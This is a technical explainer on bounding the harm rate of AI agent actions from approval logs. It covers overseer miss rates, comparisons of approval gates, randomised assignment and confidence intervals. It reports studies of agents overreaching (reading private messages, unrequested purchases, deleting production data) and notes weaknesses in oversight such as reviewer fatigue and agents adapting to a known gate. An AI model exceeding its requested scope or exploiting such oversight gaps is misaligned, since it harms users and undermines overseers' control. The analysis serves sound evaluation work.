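
Statisticians often assume a limit on how much hidden factors could have changed the odds of selection. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) separates this approach from methods that directly limit the difference in outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the difference in outcomes, because it can be hard to reason about what influenced a human decision-maker.

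For an AI agent's overseer, the odds of approval may be easier to estimate, since an assessor can show the overseer harmful actions and count the approvals. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the planted commands, odds of about 6.4 to 1. In the running example, an overseer with that miss rate would approve harmless actions at odds of about 32 to 1, so Γ would be about 5. This evidence doesn't justify using 5 for a real system. Developers reviewing their own agent's work know more than paid testers, which would raise Γ, but real harmful proposals may be less obvious than planted ones, which would lower it.

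### When a kind of action has no recorded harm

Ratio limits can be very misleading when harm is rare. Suppose 300 of the refused actions would have sent files outside the company, and the overseer approved 100 other actions of that kind, none of them harmful. Then p1(x) = 0, so Γ × p1(x) is also 0 however large Γ is, and the limit implies that all 300 refused actions would have been harmless. The odds limit has the same problem, because the odds of an event with zero probability are zero.

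Recording more features makes this worse. The log contains 97 harmful approved actions, so at most 97 kinds of action can have an observed harm rate above zero. If the assessor distinguishes 1,000 kinds, a ratio limit sets the hidden harm to zero in at least 903 of them. This narrows the interval, which the assessor may mistake for precision.

An additive limit avoids the problem:

p0(x) ≤ p1(x) + c.

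With c set at 10 percentage points, up to 30 of the 300 refused file transfers could have been harmful. Applied to the whole log without features, the same limit allows up to 303 harmful refused actions and a would-be harm rate of up to 0.400%. A single additive limit rarely suits every kind of action. Ten points is high for a command that lists files but may be far too low for one that drops a database table. Rambachan and colleagues' framework lets the limits vary with x, so an assessor can set c separately for each kind of action.

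If the overseer refused every action of some kind, p1(x) is undefined, so assumptions that multiply it or add to it give no limit. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 refused actions are of such kinds. Without a further assumption, all 100 might have been harmful. Counting them all as harmful, and using Γ = 20 for the other 2,900, raises the upper end from 0.157% to 0.255%. The assessor could instead borrow a harm rate from a similar kind of action, but would have to defend the similarity. An automated gate that always gives the same answer to the same input has this problem with every input it refuses, so the assessor must group inputs into broader kinds before applying any of these limits.

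Counting approvals for each kind of action shows where this happens. Ulichney and Coston point out that data can partly test whether every kind of case has some chance of being selected, but can't test whether outcomes are missing at random. Kinds with only a few approvals also deserve suspicion. *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026) finds that hidden differences distort estimates most where few cases have outcomes. It adds that a group with few observed outcomes can be easy to estimate when those outcomes are consistent, yet the estimate can still be fragile. This describes the 100 harmless file transfers well.

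### A proxy for harm

Suppose a second model labels every proposed action as dangerous or safe, and the log includes these labels for both approved and refused actions. The label is then a proxy for harm. Rambachan and colleagues' examples of proxies include a mortgage applicant's credit card record, which a lender can see even if it refused the mortgage.

They assume that the proxy agrees with the truth equally often in both groups. Let g(x) be the rate of agreement among approved actions, and q(x) the share of refused actions that the proxy flags as dangerous. Then

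|1 − g(x) − q(x)| ≤ p0(x) ≤ 1 − |g(x) − q(x)|.

The proxy is wrong about a share 1 − g(x) of refused actions. When q(x) is neither very small nor very large, p0(x) is highest if all the errors are missed harms and lowest if they are all false alarms.

Suppose the second model flags 80% of the harmful approved actions, 1% of the harmless approved ones, and 40% of the refused ones. It is correct on about 99% of approved actions, so p0 is between 39% and 41%, and the would-be harm rate is between 1.27% and 1.33%. The interval for the would-be harm rate is about 0.06 percentage points wide, roughly as narrow as the one from Γ = 20 without features.

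The precision is misleading because 99.9% of approved actions are harmless, so agreement mostly measures how well the model recognises harmless actions. A useless model that called every action safe would agree with the truth on 99.9% of approved actions. For this model, g = 0.999 and q = 0, and the formula gives p0 = 0.1% exactly, the missing-at-random answer.

For rare harms it makes more sense to assume that the proxy flags the same share s of harmful actions in both groups, and the same share f of harmless ones. Then q = s × p0 + f × (1 − p0), and so

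p0 = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the same data, this gives p0 = 49% and a would-be harm rate of 1.58%, well outside the earlier interval. The useless model now gives 0/0, an undefined result that better reflects its lack of information. But 49% is probably too high. Harmful actions that an overseer caught are likely to be more blatant than those it missed, and harmless actions that it refused are likely to look more dangerous than those it approved. The model would then flag both harmful and harmless actions more often among those refused, and the formula would count the extra flags as extra harm.

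### The Australian loan study

Rambachan and colleagues tried their methods on 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, and varied the upper limit Γ.

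They first built new credit scores that predicted the highest default risk consistent with Γ = 1, 2 or 3. That highest risk is

p1(x) × (1 + (Γ − 1) × P(D=0 | X=x)),

so raising Γ to 2 nearly doubles the predicted risk of applicants whom the bank almost never funded and barely changes that of applicants it almost always funded. The ranking of applicants therefore changes as well as the level of risk. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the one with Γ = 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The number of recent credit card applications had no weight in the ordinary score, but it had some in every score with Γ above 1.

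The researchers then estimated how well a score trained only on funded loans would perform on all applicants. Its mean squared error was 0.143 under missing at random and between 0.138 and 0.182 with Γ = 2. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.637 under missing at random and between 0.575 and 0.705 with Γ = 1.5.

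The score's squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. This finding was fairly robust, since the gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The area under the curve, however, was nearly the same for both income groups even under missing at random, and the two intervals overlapped almost completely with Γ = 1.25.

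These results show how quickly conclusions about a score can become less precise, but there are two reasons to treat them with caution. A loan counted as funded only if the applicant also accepted the bank's terms, and the researchers note that some applicants may have found credit elsewhere. Those applicants could be safer than the ones who accepted, which would violate the assumption that unfunded applicants are at least as risky as funded ones. The squared errors are also surprisingly large. Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, so a score of zero for everyone would have had a squared error of about 0.02 on those loans.

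### Bounding a risk score's true and false positive rates

The same method can evaluate a risk score for an agent's actions. The score's true positive rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Among approved actions, a crude score that flags every deletion has a true positive rate of 41% (40 of the 97 harmful actions) and a false positive rate of 2.0%. If refused actions of each type are 1 to 20 times as risky as approved actions of the same type, there are between 90 and 1,040 harmful deletions and between 57.3 and 63 other harmful actions, counting both approved and refused actions.

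The true positive rate is highest when the flagged type has as much hidden harm as the limits allow and the unflagged type has as little, which gives 1,040 / (1,040 + 57.3), or 95%. It is lowest in the reverse case, at 90 / (90 + 63), or 59%. The false positive rate lies between 3.5% and 4.4%. The rates computed from approved actions alone, 41% and 2.0%, are below these ranges, so on these assumptions they understate both how much harm the score catches and how many false alarms it raises.

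With many features, this can't be done by hand. Rambachan and colleagues write the problem as a ratio of two linear functions of the unknown δ(x). A standard change of variables turns it into a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly. Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives bounds on the whole ROC curve. In simulations where they knew the correct bounds on the true positive rate, their estimates were off by at most 0.004 on average, with as few as 500 cases. However, the simulated outcome occurred in roughly half of the selected cases, so the simulations are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for harms that occur once in a thousand cases.

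### Choosing Γ, and whether it is arbitrary

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* lists the difficulty of choosing such parameters as one reason applied researchers long made little use of these methods. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that the choice is ad hoc and can give overly loose bounds. They propose bounding a medical model's error using partial information about what drove selection. But their method requires the selected data to record everything that drove selection, so it would not help when a reviewer acts on knowledge missing from the log.

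A better reply to the objection is to find the largest Γ at which the conclusion still holds, called the breakdown value, instead of choosing a single Γ. For example, the would-be harm rate is below 0.5% as long as fewer than 403 of the 3,000 refused actions were harmful, which without features corresponds to a Γ of about 134. Two people who put Γ at 20 and 100 can therefore both accept that the rate is below 0.5%.

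This reply is only partly successful, because the breakdown value depends on the scale:

| Type of limit | Breakdown value without features | Breakdown value within types |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 134 | 8.0 |
| Odds | 155 | 9.3 |
| Difference | 13.3 points | 11.8 points |

All six values of Γ correspond to the same 403 harmful actions, so a vendor could quote 134 to make a claim sound very safe, and a critic could quote 8 to make the same claim sound fragile. We think assessors should report the number of harmful actions alongside any Γ, because readers can judge a statement like "this holds unless more than 13% of what the overseer blocked was harmful".

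Researchers disagree about how much interpretation a limit needs. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), some think it is enough to know that the baseline assumption may be false for some reason. Others, including the economist James Heckman, have argued that such analyses would be more influential if they rested on explicit, interpretable models. Heckman's view seems right for approval logs, because most people can't interpret a ratio of 134 until someone translates it into a miss rate or a number of actions.

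Recorded variables can serve as a benchmark for the strength of a hidden factor. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) measures how strongly each recorded variable is related to selection and to the outcome, then checks whether a hidden factor would have to be much stronger to overturn the result. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a new software feature, starting from the weakest hidden factor that would reduce the estimated effect to zero.

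In the running example, the difference between deletions and other actions makes refused actions about 17 times as risky as approved ones. If a hidden factor were equally strong within each type, Γ would be 17, well above the breakdown value of 8, and the would-be harm rate could reach about 0.94%. An assessor who finds such a factor plausible should not accept the 0.5% claim. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because what a developer knows about a command may matter more than anything in the log.

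Someone has to decide which values of Γ are plausible. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose the limit in practice, based on their prior beliefs about hidden factors. For an approval log, the vendor is a poor choice, because a smaller Γ makes its agent look safer. Whoever will answer for the harm if the approval step is loosened should talk to the people who refused the actions, then write down a range before anyone computes the interval. Comparing overseers who differ in strictness can sometimes narrow that range, and an audit of refused actions can show whether 403 harmful ones is realistic.

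## Using differences between overseers

The previous section's bounds on the harm rate of refused actions relied on judgement. A second overseer can replace part of that judgement with data, because an action that one overseer refuses might have been approved by another. The idea comes from research on bail, where courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random and some judges release many more people than others.

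Suppose a company has a strict reviewer and a lenient one, and software assigns each proposed action to one of them at random. Apart from sampling error, both reviewers then see the same mix of actions, so the same fraction would cause harm if approved. Each reviewer's log gives a worst-case interval for this harm rate, and the true rate must lie in both intervals.

| | Approved | Approved and harmful, as a share of all actions | Would-be harm rate |
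|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 80% | 1% | 1% to 21% |
| Lenient reviewer | 99% | 3% | 3% to 4% |
| Both together | | | 3% to 4% |

The overlap is the lenient reviewer's interval. This always happens when the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, because the lenient reviewer's log then contains at least as many harmful actions and at least as many harmless ones as the strict reviewer's. However, getting the narrower interval meant letting through three times as much harm.

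Data from two overseers narrow the bounds more when the overseers make different mistakes. Suppose one overseer approves 90% of actions, and 4% of all actions are both approved and harmful. The harm rate if every action were approved is then between 4% and 14%. If another overseer approves 95% of the same actions, and 2% of all actions are both approved and harmful, the rate is between 2% and 7%. Together, these intervals put the rate between 4% and 7%. The first overseer is worse on both measures, but their log is still useful because it raises the lower bound from 2% to 4%.

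Let Z be the overseer who received the action. For any number of overseers, the would-be harm rate h satisfies

max over z of P(D=1, Y\*=1 | Z=z) ≤ h ≤ 1 − max over z of P(D=1, Y\*=0 | Z=z).

The lower end is the largest share of actions that any one overseer approved and that proved harmful. The upper end is 1 minus the largest share that any one overseer approved and that proved harmless. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) proves this result for each set of recorded features.

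Recorded features can narrow the overall bounds a great deal when there are several overseers, although they did nothing with only one. Suppose half of all actions are file operations and half are network requests. The first reviewer approves 99% of file operations and 80% of network requests, and 1% of all file operations and 0.5% of all network requests are both approved and harmful. The second reviewer's figures are the same with the two action types swapped. If features are ignored, each reviewer's data give the same interval for the overall would-be harm rate, 0.75% to 11.25%. With features, the first reviewer's data put the rate for file operations between 1% and 2%, and the second reviewer's data do the same for network requests, so the overall rate is also between 1% and 2%.

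### Why the overlap is sharp, and what an empty overlap means

The bounds are sharp because every rate h in the overlap is consistent with the logs and with random assignment. Suppose an overseer refused a share q of their actions, and a share r of all their actions were approved and proved harmful. If a fraction (h − r)/q of the refused actions would have been harmful, this overseer's would-be harm rate is h. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 because h is at least r and at most r + q. Doing this for every overseer leaves the logs unchanged and gives all overseers the same would-be harm rate, as random assignment requires.

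If h = 3.5% in the first example, 12.5% of the actions the strict reviewer refused and half of those the lenient reviewer refused would have been harmful. The imagined world must also specify whether the other reviewer would have approved each action. We can draw those decisions at random, using each reviewer's approval rates for harmful and for harmless actions. Chen and colleagues prove sharpness with much the same construction.

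Sometimes the intervals don't overlap at all. If one reviewer's log implies a rate between 1% and 4% and another's implies 5% to 6%, no single rate fits both, so one of the assumptions must be false. Chen and colleagues list three:

- Overseers differ in how often they approve actions with the same recorded features.
- The assignment is unrelated to whether an action is harmful, and to anything unrecorded that affects harm.
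- The choice of overseer affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to approve.

They treat the last condition as automatically met, because in their setting the true outcome and the decision fully determine the recorded outcome. We don't think an assessor of AI agents can assume this. One reviewer may edit commands before approving them, or may report damage that another would repair without reporting.

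Overlapping intervals don't prove that the assumptions hold. When harm is rare, the test is very weak and would usually miss even a badly broken assignment of actions to overseers. Two intervals fail to overlap only if one overseer's rate of approved harm exceeds the other's rate of approved harm plus its refusal rate. If every overseer refuses at least 3% of actions, then some overseer would have to approve harmful actions at a rate above 3% of all the actions it sees.

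### When two overseers give a single number

Under a stronger assumption, the logs of two overseers determine the would-be harm rate exactly:

h = (difference in approved harm) / (difference in approval rate).

For the strict and lenient reviewers, this gives 2/19, or 10.5%. But we know the rate is at most 4%, so the assumption behind the formula must be false here. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, 10.5% is the harm rate of the actions that only the lenient reviewer approves. The formula relies on those actions being typical of all actions, but they are the ones the strict reviewer would reject.

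Chen and colleagues show that the formula is correct exactly when a condition they call "no unmeasured common effect modifiers" holds. For two overseers, this means that among actions with the same recorded features, the gap between the overseers' chances of approving an action is uncorrelated with the action's chance of being harmful. The condition fails when a strict overseer concentrates on dangerous actions, which is what most people would want a strict overseer to do.

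The condition holds if the log records everything that helps predict harm, or if the unrecorded factors that influence overseers are unrelated to those that make actions harmful. In both cases outcomes are missing at random, so a second overseer isn't needed. The paper's third example lets overseers use private knowledge, provided that it changes each overseer's probability of approval by the same number of percentage points. If learning that a database is live makes the lenient reviewer 50 points less likely to approve a command, it must make the strict reviewer 50 points less likely too. This assumption seems hard to defend when one reviewer approves 99% of actions and the other 80%.

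Without the condition, only the bounds remain. For two overseers, Chen and colleagues check them against a method that the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. The method divides actions into eight groups of unknown size, according to whether each overseer would approve the action and whether it is harmful. The logs fix certain sums of these sizes, and a linear program finds the smallest and largest possible totals for the four harmful groups. These totals match the ends of the overlap between the two intervals.

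Chen and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 10,459 approved home loans, for which they knew every outcome. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused, and trained classifiers on the rest. Classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the exact formula, even where the exact formula was valid. The researchers suggest that the formula is hard to estimate because it is a ratio. The same problem is likely when assessing gates, because if two gates have approval rates of 97% and 95%, the difference in the denominator is only two percentage points.

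### Contraction

The paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that named the selective labels problem also proposed a way to evaluate a new decision rule, called contraction. Applied to a new gate, with 10,000 actions for each of the two reviewers, it works as follows:

1. Take the overseer who approves the most. The lenient reviewer approved 9,900 actions, of which 300 were harmful.
2. Have the new gate rank those 9,900 actions by risk.
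3. Remove the riskiest until the approval rate falls to the level of interest. To reach the strict reviewer's 80%, remove 1,900 actions and keep 8,000.
4. Count the harmful actions that remain and divide by all 10,000.

Suppose 230 of the 1,900 removed actions were harmful. The 70 harmful actions that remain give the gate a harm rate under oversight of 0.7%. The strict reviewer approved the same share of actions with a harm rate of 1%, so the gate looks better. The comparison is fair because random assignment gave the two reviewers the same mix of actions.

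Rambachan and colleagues point out that this kind of calculation returns only one value from an identified set. In this example, contraction assumes that the gate would refuse all 100 actions that the lenient reviewer refused. We can check this assumption by running the gate on all 10,000 actions. Suppose 40 of those 100 are not among the gate's riskiest 2,000. The gate would approve those 40 and instead refuse the next 40 in its ranking of the approved actions.

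If 5 of the next 40 were harmful, 65 harmful actions remain among those with known outcomes. The actions with unknown outcomes may include up to 40 more, so the gate's harm rate under oversight is between 0.65% and 1.05%. Contraction gives 0.7% because it replaces 40 unknown outcomes with 40 known ones. The gate is probably better than the strict reviewer, but the lenient reviewer's log does not rule out that it is slightly worse.

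Contraction also cannot evaluate a gate that approves more than the most lenient overseer, because it only ever removes approvals.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) derives sharp bounds for a new decision rule using the data from both groups in a randomised trial. D'Amour explains that these bounds can be tighter than those from a comparison with the most lenient overseer alone. Among the actions that the new gate would approve, the analyst finds the share that each overseer approved and that proved harmful, and the share that each approved and that proved harmless. The analyst then takes the larger harmful share and the larger harmless share, even if they come from different overseers, and treats only the remaining actions as unknown. The analyst can't pool all the approvals, because nobody knows how many actions both overseers would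 have approved.

### Comparing two gates without knowing the harm rate

An assessor may only want to know which of two gates is better. Having software assign each of an agent's actions at random to gate A or gate B can provide much of the answer, even if the would-be harm rate remains very uncertain.

| Share of the gate's assigned actions | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 97% | 95% |
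| Approved and harmful | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Approved and harmless | 96.90% | 94.96% |
| Would-be harm rate from this log alone | 0.10% to 3.10% | 0.04% to 5.04% |

The harmful actions that gate A stops make up h − 0.10% of all actions sent to it, and those that gate B stops make up h − 0.04%. We don't know h, but it cancels when we subtract, so gate B stops 0.06 percentage points more, or 60 more harmful actions per 100,000.

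We can calculate the difference in false refusals the same way. The harmless share of proposed actions is 1 − h for both gates. Harmless actions approved by gate A make up 96.90% of all proposed actions, and those approved by gate B make up 94.96%. Gate B therefore refuses 1.94 percentage points more, or 1,940 more harmless actions per 100,000 proposed. As a check, these and the 60 extra harmful actions it refuses add up to its 2,000 extra refusals.

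Gate A's miss rate is 0.10%/h and gate B's is 0.04%/h, so gate A misses harmful actions 2.5 times as often as gate B, whatever the value of h.

Gate A can miss at most 100% of harmful actions, so this ratio also means that gate B misses at most 40%. Gate B's log alone would be consistent with a miss rate of 100%.

Other comparisons still depend on h. The difference between the two miss rates is 60 percentage points if h is 0.10% but only about 2 points if h is 3.10%. We can therefore say that gate B cuts misses by 60%, but it catches an additional 60% of the harmful actions only if h is 0.10%.

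Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result for the difference in classification risk, their term for the share of missed harms plus a weight ℓ times the share of false refusals. In the example, switching from gate A to gate B changes this risk by −0.06 + 1.94ℓ percentage points, so gate B is better if a missed harm is more than about 32 times as bad as a false refusal. D'Amour shows that an analyst can compute the change from the differences in approval rate and approved harm, which many teams already track.

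With the same data, we can test assumptions that we could not test with a single log. If each gate's outcomes were missing at random without conditioning on features, the harm rate among approved actions would be the same for both gates. The rates are 0.103% for gate A and 0.042% for gate B, so the assumption is false for at least one gate.

A limit of Γ = 20 on gate B's refused actions is also too low. Gate A's log shows that at least 0.10% of proposed actions are harmful, but the harmful actions that gate B approved were only 0.04% of those proposed to it. The other 0.06% or more must be among the 5% that gate B refused, so at least 1.2% of its refused actions were harmful, more than 28 times the rate among its approved actions. The upper end of gate A's interval implies that at most 61% of gate B's refused actions were harmful. Rambachan and colleagues use random assignment in this way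 to get further limits on how refused and approved actions differ.

The cancellation works only if both gates review the same agent. Two versions of an agent have different would-be harm rates, so comparing them under one gate does not narrow the wide range found earlier.

Automated gates allow a better experiment than human reviewers. D'Amour notes that an analyst can run an automated system on past cases, but cannot observe how a person would have decided the same case under other conditions. Two automated gates could therefore both review every action, with the decision that takes effect chosen at random.

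Suppose gates A and B refuse the same 2% of proposed actions, A alone refuses another 1%, and B alone refuses another 3%. Some of the actions they disagree on will run, so we can estimate how often those are harmful. Only the outcomes of the 2% that both gates refuse remain unknown. If harmful actions among the other 98% make up 0.11% of all proposals, the would-be harm rate is between 0.11% and 2.11%, an interval one percentage point narrower than gate A's.

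### A randomised trial of bail decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their methods to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, based on age and criminal history, leads to a recommendation for one or the other. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case, with equal probability. The two "overseers" are therefore the same judge with and without the score, and a signature bond corresponds to approval.

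The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Its main outcome, new criminal activity, occurred in 25% of the cases. As with gates, nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have committed no crime if released on a signature bond. But the total number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, whether or not they were given cash bail, is the same in both groups on average, so we can estimate how much the groups differ in unnecessary cash bail.

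Showing the judge the recommendation changed some decisions. In the preprint *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge agreed with the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases without seeing it and in 716 of 948 cases after seeing it. The share of people given cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. The preprint reports no significant change in the overall error rate, in missed offenders or in unnecessary cash bail, and describes the estimates as relatively precise.

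The data give only bounds on how the score would have performed without the judge, because no group in the trial received decisions from the score alone. Even so, the bounds show that the score would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offender. For smaller weights, the data don't determine which was better. The language model Llama 3, given the same information as the score, was also harsher than the judge.

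These results are meant to illustrate the method, because the data are interim. A bail decision also gives looser control than an approval gate. Some people pay cash bail and go free, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

Randomisation was valuable here because earlier studies with weaker designs had found conflicting results. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe studies that compared courts before and after reforms that included such scores. One found that new criminal activity fell from 20% to 15%, while others found no meaningful change. Courts change in many ways over time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes.

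The trial depended on two conditions that could easily fail for an AI agent. First, defendants were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen the score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. An agent that knows which gate is reviewing it might propose different actions. Second, one case was not supposed to influence another, and the researchers analysed only first arrests to make this more credible. In an agent's session, a refusal affects what the agent proposes next, so two gates may end up reviewing different mixes of actions even if their sessions began alike.

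### A randomised study of permission rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent that handles email, travel and purchases. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others saw only the actions that a model escalated. A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

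All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan had classified the actions beforehand, so no outcomes were missing.

| | Approved every action | Model escalated some actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
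| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The block rates are comparable because every participant faced the same seven overreach actions and all seven count in the denominator. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules had a block rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of people in the group with model escalation, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

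Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with standing rules. They make up 19 of its 35 members. Among the participants recruited earlier, the two gaps were somewhat larger, at 25 and 19 points, so the extra recruitment does not explain the result.

The approval rates in the last row of the table aren't directly comparable. People in the first two groups saw a prompt for every overreach action, but people with standing rules saw one only if their rule for that kind of action was "ask". Their "never" rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions in that group, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The 66.8% therefore leaves out many of the actions these participants most clearly objected to.

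Worst-case bounds can show how much the missing prompts matter. Participants with standing rules approved 133 of 245 overreach actions at a prompt and never saw a prompt for 46. If they had seen a prompt for all 245, they would have approved between 133 (54%) and 179 (73%). Even the lower figure is above the approval rates in the other two groups, so the missing prompts can't explain the whole gap in this sample, although they could explain part of it.

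The study compares whole designs, so it can't be used to determine why people with standing rules approved more. It also involved no real money or data. Overreach is not always harmful, either. For example, every participant with standing rules who saw the request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and most people would probably not mind such a call.

### When users choose their own overseer

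Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated gate. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level the company tested. However, Anthropic had not randomly assigned users to manual approval or the gate, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

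People who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Suppose that 20% of flagged sessions involving production systems and 0.4% of other flagged sessions contain serious harm, under either kind of oversight. If production work makes up 30% of flagged manual sessions and 10% of flagged automated ones, the overall rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, the figures Anthropic reported. The whole gap would then come from users choosing manual approval for riskier work.

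This is only an illustration, and the bias could run the other way if people trusted the gate with long, ambitious tasks. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by choosing at random which accounts received the new default first. Analysts would compare all accounts offered the new default, including those that switched back, with all accounts still on the old one. That would measure the effect of changing the default, which is the decision the company faced.

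Comparing decisions within a session doesn't solve the problem either. Claude Code falls back to manual approval when the gate blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then reviews actions from sessions in which the gate has already blocked actions repeatedly, so a low approval rate might be due more to the actions than to the person reviewing them.

Treating a fresh reviewer as a strict overseer and a tired one as a lenient overseer is also a poor substitute for random assignment, because the actions may change over a session too. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But a coding agent often begins by reading files and ends by publishing its changes, so the later actions may be more dangerous as well as less carefully reviewed.

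Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of early actions and 99% of late ones, and that 0.05% of early actions and 0.5% of late ones are both approved and harmful. The worst-case intervals for the would-be harm rate are then 0.05% to 5.05% for early actions and 0.5% to 1.5% for late ones. An analyst who treated timing as random would report the overlap, 0.5% to 1.5%. If early and late actions can differ in how dangerous they are, the analyst has to average the two intervals instead, which gives 0.28% to 3.28% when there are equal numbers of each. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the log, because the two intervals overlap.

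A company could study fatigue properly by sending some late prompts, chosen at random, to a fresh reviewer. It could also route risky actions to senior reviewers and still use this section's methods, as long as it records the features it uses to route them and assigns reviewers at random among actions with the same features.

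## Allowing for limited data and for severe harm

The bounds so far mostly leave out sampling error and count every harm as equally bad. A claim about only the 100,000 actions in the log has no sampling error, because the log contains all of them. Of these, 97 approved actions were harmful, and between 0 and 3,000 refused ones would have been. Sampling error arises when an assessor treats the log as a random sample of the agent's proposed actions to estimate how often its future actions will be harmful. Both ends of the interval are then estimates.

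### Confidence intervals for bounds

In the running example, each end of the interval is a simple proportion. The lower end, θL, is the share of proposed actions that were approved and harmful (97 in 100,000). The upper end, θU, is the share that were either refused or harmful (3,097 in 100,000). The standard error of each is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where n is the number of proposed actions, which gives 0.0098 percentage points for the lower end and 0.0548 for the upper. A confidence interval extends both ends outwards:

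from θL − c × SE(θL) to θU + c × SE(θU).

The multiplier c depends on what the interval is supposed to contain. With c = 1.96, the interval contains the whole identified set in at least 95% of large samples, and in the running example it runs from 0.078% to 3.204%. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) proposed an interval that contains the true value with 95% probability, wherever in the identified set that value lies. Here c is 1.645, and the interval runs from 0.081% to 3.187%.

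The smaller multiplier is enough because the true rate cannot be close to both ends of a wide set. If the true rate is 3.097%, the interval can realistically miss it only because the estimated upper end is too low, so the whole 5% chance of error can go to that end. In a narrow set both kinds of miss are possible, and c has to rise. Imbens and Manski choose c to solve

Φ(c + (θU − θL)/SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

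where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE is the larger of the two standard errors. If the log had the same 97 harms but only ten refused actions, c would be about 1.68. With one refused action it would be 1.91, and with none 1.96. An analyst who used 1.645 regardless could end up with close to 90% coverage, and with a narrower interval when a few outcomes were missing than when none were.

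For a claim such as "the would-be harm rate is below 3.2%", covering the true value is enough. The choice makes little difference in this log, because the refused actions account for nearly all of the width:

| Proposed actions, in the same proportions | 95% interval for the would-be harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.081% to 3.187% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.092% to 3.125% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.095% to 3.106% |
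| Unlimited | 0.097% to 3.097% |

Sampling error matters more once an assumption has narrowed the bounds. If refused actions are 1 to 20 times as risky as approved ones, the identified set is 0.100% to 0.157%, and the 95% interval is 0.083% to 0.183%. Over 40% of the interval's width comes from sampling error, which more logging would reduce. When the bounds depend on many recorded features, the analyst has to estimate harm rates with a statistical model. Rambachan and colleagues provide estimators for this case. For overall measures such as mean squared error, the estimated bounds have approximately normal errors in large samples, so the analyst can build the same kind of interval around them.

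When several overseers' logs are combined, the estimated overlap of their intervals is too narrow on average. The largest of the estimated lower ends tends to be too high, because chance partly determines which is largest, and the smallest upper end tends to be too low for the same reason. A simple remedy for two overseers is to compute a 97.5% interval for each and take the overlap. For the strict and lenient reviewers in the previous section, with 10,000 actions each, this gives 2.7% to 4.4% instead of 3% to 4%.

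*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) confirms that Imbens and Manski's interval is valid for most missing-data bounds, because the estimated upper end can never fall below the lower one. That guarantee no longer holds when an analyst intersects bounds. If an assumption such as random assignment is false, the intervals may barely overlap, leaving a very short interval that looks precise. An assessor who gets a surprisingly narrow overlap should suspect the assumptions before trusting the result.

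### When no harm is recorded

If none of the 97,000 approved actions had proved harmful, the normal formula would give p1 a standard error of zero, implying that approved actions are never harmful. Imbens and Manski's result would not apply, because it requires the recorded outcomes to vary.

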